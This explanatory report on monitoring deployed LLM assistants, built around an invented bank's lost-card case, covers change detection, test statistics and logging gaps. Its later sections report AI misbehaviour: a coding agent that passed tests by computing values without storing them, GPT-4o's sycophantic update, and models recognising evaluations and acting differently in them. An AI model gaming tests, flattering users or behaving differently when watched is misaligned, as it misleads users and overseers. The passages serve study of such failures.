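Token probabilities reveal smaller changes to a model than finished replies do. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these values. The values vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest unit of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

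Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They can't be certain that all of these were real, but they counted only jumps of at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. When they asked several hosts about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method's main weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities it relies on.

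*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from an API's replies. The method searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. An unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Of 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days, 8 showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size.

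All these methods detect a difference, which may not be a decline. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but a bank's customers may never have noticed the change. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of a difference and the change in accuracy on programming tasks.

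The same caution applies to the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attaches to some API replies and that is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes in spring 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. The most stable of the six model names they tested, a pinned snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes in two months. They conclude, surely correctly, that the fingerprint can't serve as a stable reference. But this doesn't show that the snapshot behaved in 37 different ways, because they didn't measure whether the differences affected the replies. By their own definition, an identifier is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. The log-probability study found no changes at any of 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, which suggests that many backend differences are harmless.

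### How many test runs the bank would need

The bank usually can't run these tests on the model directly because the vendor's software stands in between, but it can send fixed questions through the whole assistant. That would also reveal changes to the vendor's prompt or the host's filter, but not which of them had changed. The bank can also measure something that matters to its customers, such as how often the assistant refuses a legitimate request.

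Suppose that the assistant refused 8 of 200 test requests in March (4%) and 20 of 200 in April (10%). If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the refusal rate would be the combined one, 28 out of 400, or 7%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance, would then be

√(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0255

The observed difference is 0.06, so z = 0.06 / 0.0255 ≈ 2.35. By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that far from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The bank therefore has good reason to investigate. However, if the true rates were exactly 4% and 10%, a test of this size would miss the change about one time in three.

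Smaller changes need far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%, at the same 5% threshold, the bank would need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

runs before the change and as many after it. At the bank's volume, one extra percentage point means 600 more refused conversations a week, so the change is well worth detecting. The early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault would have been harder still. Even if every one of the 0.8% of misrouted requests had ended in a refusal, the rate would have risen only from 4% to about 4.8%, and the bank would have needed around 11,000 runs on each side.

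The choice of questions matters as much as their number. If the 200 runs consist of 20 questions asked ten times each, the refusal rate rises by five percentage points when the model starts refusing a single question every time. That change is real, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles other questions. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A bank that runs the test every night at the 5% threshold should expect about 18 a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence over successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total passes a limit.

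Routine monitoring can use the 60,000 conversations a week that real traffic provides without any extra runs. But customers' questions also change, so a rise in refusals in the week after a data breach may come from the questions rather than the model. Fixed prompts rule out that explanation because the questions stay the same.

### Should developers have to announce changes?

Testing from outside would matter less if developers reported their changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for requiring this. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals on fixed tests, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation. A smaller drift in its replies to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing would require a logged disclosure within a set period. They offer their numerical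 thresholds only as illustrations.

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers may optimise for the reference tests. A developer could keep the replies to those prompts steady while everything else changed, and so never reach a threshold. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but concede that this would reduce the problem without eliminating it. Ristea and Mavroudis add that if testers use one public and one secret set of prompts, and only the replies to the secret set change, this is a sign that somebody has tuned the model to the public set. To keep the second set secret, testers have to disguise their requests as ordinary traffic, with varied accounts and locations.

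The objection doesn't apply to the component trigger, which depends on what the developer did rather than on a test score. But most component changes are trivial. If the rule had applied in August 2025, the bank might have received a notice on the 29th that Anthropic had adjusted how it spread traffic across servers. Anthropic regarded that change as routine and didn't immediately connect it with the rise in complaints, so the bank could hardly have been expected to make the connection. A notice becomes useful when the bank can match it to a jump in its own test results from the same day. That is a reasonable case for using the component and drift triggers together, even if developers can partly game the drift tests.

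Abraham and Bucknall also recommend legal protection for people who benchmark models in the public interest. One condition they suggest is non-commercial intent, which would probably exclude a bank testing its supplier's model. The bank would do better to seek a contract that permits testing and requires notice of changes.

### What pinning a snapshot secures

Pinning is still the best first step for most deployers. It stops the developer from moving the bank to a new model through an alias and lets the bank decide, within limits, when to switch. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that deployers put every model update through a "compatibility gate", an automatic check that blocks updates that fail set safety and performance standards. The gate works only if the old version keeps running while the bank tests the new one. With an alias, the new version may already be answering customers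 when the test begins.

But pinning a snapshot fixes only the model, and the prompt, the filters and the bank's documents can still change. When changes to Claude Code made its results worse in spring 2026, Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so pinning the underlying model would not have prevented the problem for a company using Claude Code. Pinning also doesn't protect against faults like those of August 2025, or prove that the host serves the snapshot it names. The bank therefore still needs its fixed questions and the replies it saved on launch day.

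Pinned snapshots also expire. When the developer retires one, the bank has to move to a successor by a date it didn't choose, and its old test results don't apply to the new model. The bank should therefore start testing the successor as soon as it is available, while it can still put the same questions to both models.

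## What stops a deployer from seeing and controlling what its system does with customers?

A bank may know which model it runs and still be unable to explain a particular conversation. Suppose the customer who lost her wallet complains ten days later that no new card has arrived. The assistant froze her old card, but the bank's policy was to cancel it in her case, and the bank replaces only cancelled cards. The complaints team now has to find out why the assistant froze the card instead of cancelling it, and how many other customers are waiting for a replacement.

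*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to people in a given role to the degree that the information available to them answers the questions their role requires them to ask. The paper develops this definition using an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt. A rejected candidate, a recruiter and an auditor all need different answers from such a tool. By this definition, the bank's assistant could be transparent to the vendor's engineers but opaque to the bank's complaints team.

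### Who holds which part of the record

At the invented bank, the pieces of the lost-card conversation lie in these places:

| Part of the record | Who holds it | Can the bank get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Vendor; host for a limited time | Its own lines, yes; the vendor's lines and the assembled text only if the contract says so |
| Retrieved documents | Bank has the documents, vendor logs which passages the search picked | Documents yes, the selection only with the vendor's traces |
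| Tool calls | Vendor logs the requests, bank's systems log what they carried out | Completed actions yes, failed or malformed requests only from the vendor |
| Model's reasoning | Developer or host | A summary at best |
| Filter interventions | Host and vendor, one filter each | Vendor's by contract; from the host, only what its API returns |
| Answer | Vendor | Usually, on a dashboard or on request |
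| What then happened to the customer | Bank, in its card, payment and complaints systems | Yes, but somebody has to link it to the conversation |

The bank has the documents it supplied to the assistant and records of the results, but the vendor holds most of the records of the steps in between. The complaints team can work out part of what happened without the vendor. The card system logged a freeze at 10:42, and the transaction system logged no lookup before it, so the assistant froze the card without checking the customer's recent payments. But these logs don't show whether the search had given the model the rule on cancellation. If it had, the model failed to apply the rule. If it hadn't, the bank needs to fix its documents or the search, and a better model might not help.

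The host also keeps copies for its own purposes. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse of its API, and these logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers. If the customer had complained in week six, the host's copy would probably have been deleted.

### Why the reasoning is missing

Many current models generate intermediate text, called reasoning or chain of thought, before they reply. A deployer may want to read it to find out why the assistant froze the card, but OpenAI's API doesn't reveal this text, according to the company's *Reasoning models*. API customers still pay for it, and in one example response, it makes up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. They can request a summary instead.

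Anthropic also returns only a readable summary of the reasoning, and many of its models omit even that unless the API customer changes a setting. Anthropic says a different model writes the summary. The API returns the full reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with each turn so that the model can continue from them. The vendor's trace may therefore contain all of the reasoning in a form that nobody at the vendor or the bank can read.

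Reasoning summaries can also disappear. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that the "concise" summary setting had begun to return nothing on several GPT-5 models. A vendor that relied on that setting would have stored blanks instead of summaries. The bank could avoid the problem by using an open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning is available to whoever runs it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that its hosted models don't offer this.

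For most complaints, though, a missing prompt matters more than missing reasoning. If the bank has the complete input and the snapshot is still available, the vendor can run the conversation fifty times against a dummy account and count how often the assistant freezes the card. It can then move the cancellation policy to the top of the input and count again. Comparing the counts shows whether the policy's position affects the outcome, which a summary of the reasoning may not show.

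For some accounts and models, Anthropic's API returns an error during a replay if anything before a block of encrypted reasoning has changed. The vendor can drop the block, but the model then runs without that reasoning, so the test no longer repeats the original conversation exactly.

### What practitioners told NIST

The most systematic list of such obstacles comes from Rao and colleagues at NIST, who published it in March 2026. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and they also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

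- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs consistently
- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: whether attackers can exploit or misuse it
- compliance: whether it follows laws and policies
- large-scale impacts: what it does to society more widely

Five groups of obstacles came up across all six. Practitioners lacked trusted methods and tools, couldn't see enough of the system, struggled with the pace of change, worked under incentives that discouraged monitoring, and were short of money and qualified staff.

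The NIST report lists obstacles raised by practitioners and in papers, but it doesn't measure how common each one is, because NIST didn't ask a representative sample of organisations the same questions. The quotations come from notes, since nobody recorded the sessions. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, and they could choose more than one role. The list may therefore miss problems that only a deployer's staff, such as a bank's complaints team, would notice.

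A later review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), counts how many of its 94 papers, product pages and other documents report each problem. Difficulty in tracing a fault to one component appears in 31, unclear ownership or missing skills in 30, dependence on manual work in 16, a lack of correct answers to compare with in 15, and privacy problems in 10. Because 39 of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, these counts partly reflect what sellers choose to write about. The two lists overlap enough to suggest that the problems are real, but neither shows what share of deployers face them.

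### Matching logs from several companies

The host, the vendor and the bank each keep their own logs, with their own identifiers and clocks. To reconstruct the lost-card conversation, somebody has to match a request at the host with a trace at the vendor and an entry in the card system. The time of day isn't enough to match them, because the system handles 60,000 conversations a week, an average of six a minute, with many more at busy times. The usual remedy is to attach a shared conversation number to every request. This is easy to specify before launch, but adding it later is tedious because several companies have to change their software.

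Participants in NIST's workshops named logging across distributed infrastructure as a separate obstacle. This obstacle also helps explain why tracing faults ranks first in the 2026 review's count. The assistant may have frozen the card because it received an outdated policy, because it misapplied the current one, or because the vendor never connected the cancellation tool and a freeze was the closest action available. The customer gets the same wrong result each time, and the deployer can identify the cause only from the combined logs. The review found few tools that diagnose faults across components.

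### No correct answer to compare with

Live conversations don't come with a correct answer, so even with a complete record, a reviewer has to use the bank's policies and the customer's transactions to work out what the assistant should have done. The average task in the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues needed 18.6 documents, so a reviewer who can read a conversation in three minutes may need far longer to decide whether the assistant handled it correctly.

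Sometimes a deployer can only find out late whether its system acted correctly. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team whose insurance agent gets feedback only through real consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Programming agents are easier to check because tests can be run on the code they write. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on feedback, monitoring and comparing how versions performed with real users.

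Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. If the assistant flags a payment as fraud and the bank blocks it, the bank may never learn whether the payment was genuine. A record of confirmed fraud would then leave out many of the cases where the assistant had the most effect.

Customer feedback reveals only part of what a system does. One NIST participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The customer who lost her wallet had no reason to complain until the new card failed to arrive.

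### Conversations that staff can't read, or have no time to read

Privacy obligations may keep a deployer from seeing what its system does with customers. Customers tell a bank about their debts, divorces and illnesses. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing. A bank that made its vendor promise not to store full conversations might later find that nobody can investigate a complaint.

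Removing personal details reduces the privacy risk, but it can remove information a reviewer needs. For example, if the transactions are blacked out, the reviewer can't see that one of them made cancellation compulsory. Tools that report only patterns across many conversations protect customers better, but they can't resolve an individual complaint. In the 2026 review, only six sources offer any way to address privacy problems in monitoring.

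Limited staff time also restricts how much a deployer can see. Two full-time reviewers could read less than 3% of the bank's conversations. If the bank opened the assistant to mortgage customers and traffic doubled, that share would halve, and the reviewers would also have to learn mortgage policy.

Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues save reviewers' time by using an LLM judge to score confidence in each answer. Experts receive the doubtful answers, and a random share of the rest also gets a human check. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but a person sees a mistake that the judge scored with high confidence only if it happens to be in the random sample. The frozen card case could easily be such a mistake, since nothing in the reply looked wrong.

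### Whose job is it?

At the invented bank, customer service runs the assistant, the cards department writes the policies, IT maintains the connection, procurement negotiated the vendor's contract and compliance handles complaints. The complaint about the missing card reaches compliance as a delivery problem, so the team sends a new card, apologises and closes the case. Customer service never hears about it, and its dashboard still shows a resolved conversation. Each department has done its job, but nobody has corrected the assistant, and next week it will freeze another card that it should have cancelled.

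Participants in NIST's workshops asked "Who should do monitoring?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the ownership of AI systems as poorly specified, which leaves it unclear whether the companies that build them or the customers that buy them should be responsible for them.

Products do little to solve unclear ownership or missing skills. In the 2026 review, 30 sources report these problems and ten offer something to address them. By contrast, nine sources report difficulty in recognising drift, which is gradual change in a system's behaviour or in what customers ask of it, and 18 offer help. A bank can buy a drift detector more easily than it can get five departments to agree on who responds to the alarm. The detector may also work less well than expected, because for 45 of the 94 sources the review found only industry claims of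 use in production, with no evaluation to support them.

Deadlines make these gaps harder to close. A launch date usually has a senior sponsor and a budget, while a shared conversation number costs money before launch and brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong. One participant in a NIST workshop said that monitoring features need support from customers, who otherwise have no reason to pay for an extra. Others said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and make sure that the organisation could monitor each new feature before using it. These remarks aren't a measure of how much competition reduces monitoring, but they are consistent with the shortcuts that executives admitted to in EY's September survey.

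### What vendors disclose about their agents

The bank could avoid some of these problems by choosing a vendor that shares its traces, but public information gives it little help in choosing one. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public sources and correspondence with the companies. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, including guardrails and third-party testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The 13 enterprise products, which businesses use to build agents for work such as customer support, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

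The index's findings on monitoring matter more to a deployer than these totals. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Seven of the 13 enterprise products described guardrails that customers could set up, but no sandbox (a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do), which leaves customers to make the agents safe.

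HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, is one of the index's case studies. A HubSpot customer fills in a template and decides which actions need a person's approval, and the platform automatically picks an OpenAI model. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a customer record changes, can run without it. HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its product, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither side fully sees or controls what the other contributed to the finished agent.

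An empty entry in the index means only that the researchers found no public information. A large bank may learn more in contract negotiations, and some vendors probably have good logs that they don't advertise. Companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, so a vendor that specializes in banking assistants wouldn't appear in it, and the products have had almost a year to change. These gaps give the bank a reason to specify in the contract which parts of each trace it receives, how quickly it receives them, and how long the vendor keeps them.

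### What the bank can change, and when

The bank has several ways to influence its assistant, and each depends on different information:

| Lever | What the bank can do | What would tell it to act |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reword its own lines in the system prompt | Replies that break a rule, or follow a bad one |
| Document store | Correct, add or remove documents | The passages behind wrong answers |
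| Filters | Have the vendor adjust its filter; ask the host to adjust the other | Blocked messages, with the reason for each block |
| Tool permissions | Limit or withdraw an action, such as freezing a card | Tool calls matched with what happened to the account |
| Hand-over to staff | Send chosen topics or doubtful cases to people | Error rates for each topic |
| Switching off | Stop one function or the whole assistant | The number of customers harmed, and how badly |

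The bank can't retrain the model, change how it ranks conflicting instructions or rewrite the vendor's part of the prompt. It may also have less control over switching the system off than it expects. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some enterprise platforms, the deployer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

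Suppose 600 of the bank's weekly conversations are about lost cards, and the assistant gets one in ten wrong. If the bank can see traces and outcomes side by side, it may spot the pattern within days. It can then withdraw the assistant's permission to freeze cards and send all lost-card conversations to staff. At six minutes each, that adds 60 hours of work a week, or one and a half full-time jobs.

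Without that information, the bank knows only that a few complaints about cards mention the assistant. It can't tell which topics are safe, so it can be certain of stopping the errors only by switching the whole assistant off. That would send 60,000 conversations a week to staff, which is 6,000 hours of work, or 150 full-time jobs. Few managers would do that over a handful of complaints, so the assistant would stay on and about 60 customers a week would still get the wrong treatment.

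The bank also has to keep monitoring the assistant after making a change. Telling the assistant to cancel every lost card fixes the original fault but creates a new one for customers who find their card an hour later.

Tool permissions are a partial exception, because a limit the bank sets before launch works even if nobody is watching. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access, or the same access rights as the person using them. The bank could let its assistant freeze cards, because staff can easily undo a freeze, and leave all cancellations to people. This would limit the harm from a mistaken tool call, though staff would have more work. The assistant could still quote last year's charge for a replacement card, because it doesn't need a tool to do that.

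## Why do systems that pass their tests still fail with customers?

A deployer that can see and control little after launch depends heavily on its pre-launch tests. Those tests can miss serious faults, as half of the enterprises in VentureBeat's July survey found. This can happen even to a bank that tests its assistant carefully, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### What a clean run of 300 tests rules out

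Suppose the bank's testers put 300 conversations through the assistant and find no errors. If each conversation goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank wants to know how high p could be without making a clean run an extraordinary piece of luck. By convention, that means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

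Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but an assistant that mishandles one conversation in a hundred would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At the bank's volume, 1% is 600 bad conversations a week. The bank needs about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a rate above 0.1%, and 0.1% still means 60 a week.

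If the assistant mishandles one in ten lost-card customers, 60 people get the wrong treatment each week. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about three on lost cards, and there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 would show the fault. If the testers sampled only lost-card conversations, 29 would give them a 95% chance of seeing it, because the fault is a hundred times as common there. But they would first need a reason to suspect lost cards.

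The limit rises quickly once a test fails. With one failure in 300, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1.6%, or 950 conversations a week. Most teams would fix that failure and rerun the 300 tests. The assistant may well pass them all, but that doesn't bring the limit back down to 1%, because the team has adjusted the assistant to those questions. The assistant would have to pass 300 new questions to bring the limit back to 1%.

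The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what customers will ask. This is the weakest assumption in practice, because before its first launch the bank has no conversations between customers and the assistant to sample. Its testers write the questions themselves or adapt them from old chats with staff. If none of their invented customers has a suspicious payment on the account, the bank learns nothing about customers who do, even from 300,000 clean tests. Similarly, 15 rewordings of each of 20 questions are closer to 20 independent tests than to 300, and the rule's limit for 20 tests would be around 15%.

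Finally, testing only catches failures that the grader recognises. The grader is often an LLM judge, which makes errors too. If it misses half of the bad conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean tests doubles from 1% to 2%.

### Passing once and passing every time

Running each question once also hides how the failures are spread. Consider two hypothetical assistants and ten equally common questions. Assistant A always gets the same question wrong and the other nine right. Assistant B gets every question wrong one time in ten. Customers of both meet an error in 10% of conversations, but a tester would get very different results:

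| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations handled correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a clean result when each question runs once | 0% | 35% |
| Questions answered correctly four times out of four | 90% | 66% |

Assistant A never passes the test, but once the bank knows which question it gets wrong, staff can correct a document or take over that topic. Assistant B passes about one time in three. When it fails a question, a second try will probably succeed, so a team with a launch date may dismiss the failure as a glitch.

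Researchers expose an assistant like B by counting a task as passed only if the agent completes it in all k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of passing all of them is pᵏ, which falls as k rises. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied this measure to 20 simulated tasks in four fields, running each task twice under the same settings. In customer support, where tasks involved steps such as searching a knowledge base and escalating a ticket, the agent succeeded in 91.7% of single runs but in both runs only 83.3% of the time.

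In the support tasks, 8.3% of runs failed and 16.7% of pairs contained a failure. The second figure is twice the first, so if the single-run rate covers both runs in each pair, no pair failed twice. Whenever the agent failed a support task, it also completed that task under the same settings, so a tester who ran it once had an even chance of missing the problem. The travel and shopping tasks had the same pattern, with failures in 12.5% of runs and 25% of pairs.

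With so few tasks, two runs of each, and models that are now old (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), these figures don't predict how a current assistant would score. Gupta also states that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20 to 40%. The results by field don't support a figure that high, with gaps ranging from zero, for scheduling meetings, to 12.5 percentage points. Gupta cites a larger gap from τ-bench, an older benchmark, where agents completed 60% of tasks on one attempt but only 25% consistently. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, the best score also roughly halved over four attempts.

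Better models shrink the gap, but their remaining faults are harder to find. An assistant that handles each question correctly 99% of the time would pass the ten-question test nine times out of ten, but would still mishandle 600 conversations a week at the bank.

With 300 test runs, the bank can try 300 different conversations once each, which gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate, or 30 conversations ten times each, which shows whether the assistant treats customers with the same problem alike. It probably makes sense to repeat only the conversations where an inconsistent answer does the most damage, such as those that end with a blocked card or a refused refund.

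### The database that stored nothing

Adding more tests doesn't help if they check for the wrong thing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate each value when the test requested it.

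Krentsel and colleagues trace this failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they write down. Nobody had written that a database must store what its users give it, because nobody thought it needed saying. The model gap is the difference between the testers' model of the environment (not an AI model) and the conditions of real use. The testers used predictable values, whereas real users store values that nobody can calculate.

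The bank's lost-card test could easily have both gaps. Suppose a conversation passes the checklist if "the card is blocked and the customer has been told". An assistant that freezes a card it should have cancelled meets that condition, so the requirement is incomplete. If the testers also opened the test accounts the day before and put no payments on them, the test never covers the situation in which policy requires a cancellation.

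The bank has to fix both the test accounts and the checklist. If it only adds realistic payments to the accounts, the assistant will freeze the card and still pass under the old checklist. If it only corrects the checklist, the assistant will still pass because the new rule never applies to empty accounts. The database test was a little easier to fix. Random test values would have exposed that shortcut, but a program that kept everything in memory and lost it in a crash could still have passed.

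Krentsel and colleagues list ambiguity, conflict and change, as well as omission, as ways requirements can fall short. At the bank, customer service might read an instruction to "take special care with vulnerable customers" as asking for a gentler tone, while compliance reads it as requiring a hand-over. A rule that replies must be short conflicts with one that they must mention every charge, and unless somebody has decided which comes first, two graders can mark the same reply differently. A checklist that was right in March can be wrong in June because the bank has changed its policy.

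The gap between assumed and real conditions is easier to measure, because testers can vary the conditions and count how often the system succeeds. When Gupta reworded the tasks, added irrelevant details and had the simulated user correct a request halfway through, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Simulated tool faults, such as timeouts and incomplete responses, lowered the success rate of the simpler of two agent designs by another 7.5 percentage points. The bank's customers will also word requests differently, add irrelevant details and correct themselves, and its card system will sometimes be slow. Testing only with clear, one-sentence requests and tools that reply immediately will make the assistant look better than it is.

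Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, compares this to testing a medical device for patients only on trained nurses. The employee who writes the bank's test questions is like the nurse. She knows that the bank distinguishes freezing a card from cancelling it, so she uses the right word. A customer might write "pls stop my card", which could mean either.

Short tests can also miss errors whose effects appear later. If an assistant misreads a customer's account in its second message and acts on the mistake in its eighth, it will pass a test that ends after the third. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible after a further two thirds of the run's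 length. The runs came from collections of known failures, so they don't show how often tests miss such errors.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that however hard the bank works to close both gaps, nobody can generally certify them as closed in an open, changing world. People find it easier to judge a concrete case than to state the rule behind their judgment, and they discover some of their own requirements only when something violates them. In one of the paper's examples, a manager realises only after an agent has paid out a four-figure sum that refunds need human approval. Software trained to imitate the manager's past decisions wouldn't solve this, because it could match every one of them and still get a new kind of case wrong.

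The argument is convincing for open-ended work but weaker for a narrow service. An assistant that can only look up opening hours and order a replacement card can behave unexpectedly in few ways, and its owner could list nearly all of them. The bank can therefore partly control how large the gaps are, since every tool and topic it adds brings new requirements that somebody may forget to write down.

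The paper is about software that AI agents write. The bank's assistant isn't rewritten by an agent thousands of times until it passes, but the vendor's engineers do something similar more slowly when they repeatedly reword the system prompt and rerun the tests. After thirty rounds, the prompt may suit the tests better than it suits the customers. Lorica recommends keeping some test cases away from the people and agents doing the development, which also preserves the fresh questions that the rule of three requires.

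### The update that users liked

Sometimes tests pick up a problem and the company launches anyway. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the launch.

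OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to look for.

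OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores and satisfied users because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

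The scores accurately showed that users in the trial liked the model, but OpenAI wrongly treated their approval as evidence that it behaved well. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI said this signal can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward flattery, a trial that measures their approval can't reveal that a model has learned to flatter. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on a list of questions written in advance.

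OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process had no test for it. Krentsel and colleagues would call this an evaluation gap, meaning that the tests fail to enforce a written requirement. A company can in principle close this kind of gap, unlike the other two. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

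The case doesn't prove that vague unease should always stop a launch. Expert testers probably have slight doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. OpenAI would have done better to delay for a few days and test the concern, for example by writing two hundred messages in which the user is plainly wrong and counting how often each version agrees.

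The bank's pilot could mislead it in the same way. The customer who lost her wallet would probably have given five stars to the quick, friendly reply telling her that her card was frozen. A customer who threatens to leave and receives a refund he isn't entitled to will be delighted. If the bank compares two versions of its assistant by satisfaction scores alone, it will tend to choose the one that gives in more easily.

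### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

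A model can consider that it might be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Anthropic has tried to measure whether this awareness changes a model's behavior, using tools that read its internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company judged awareness of a test to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

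Models may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests with the same models in similar situations in real use. The tests placed an agent in a long task where it met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the evaluation measured made it do much better, and an incorrect description made it do much worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly, so part of the poor performance may have come from models trying to do well on something the test wasn't measuring.

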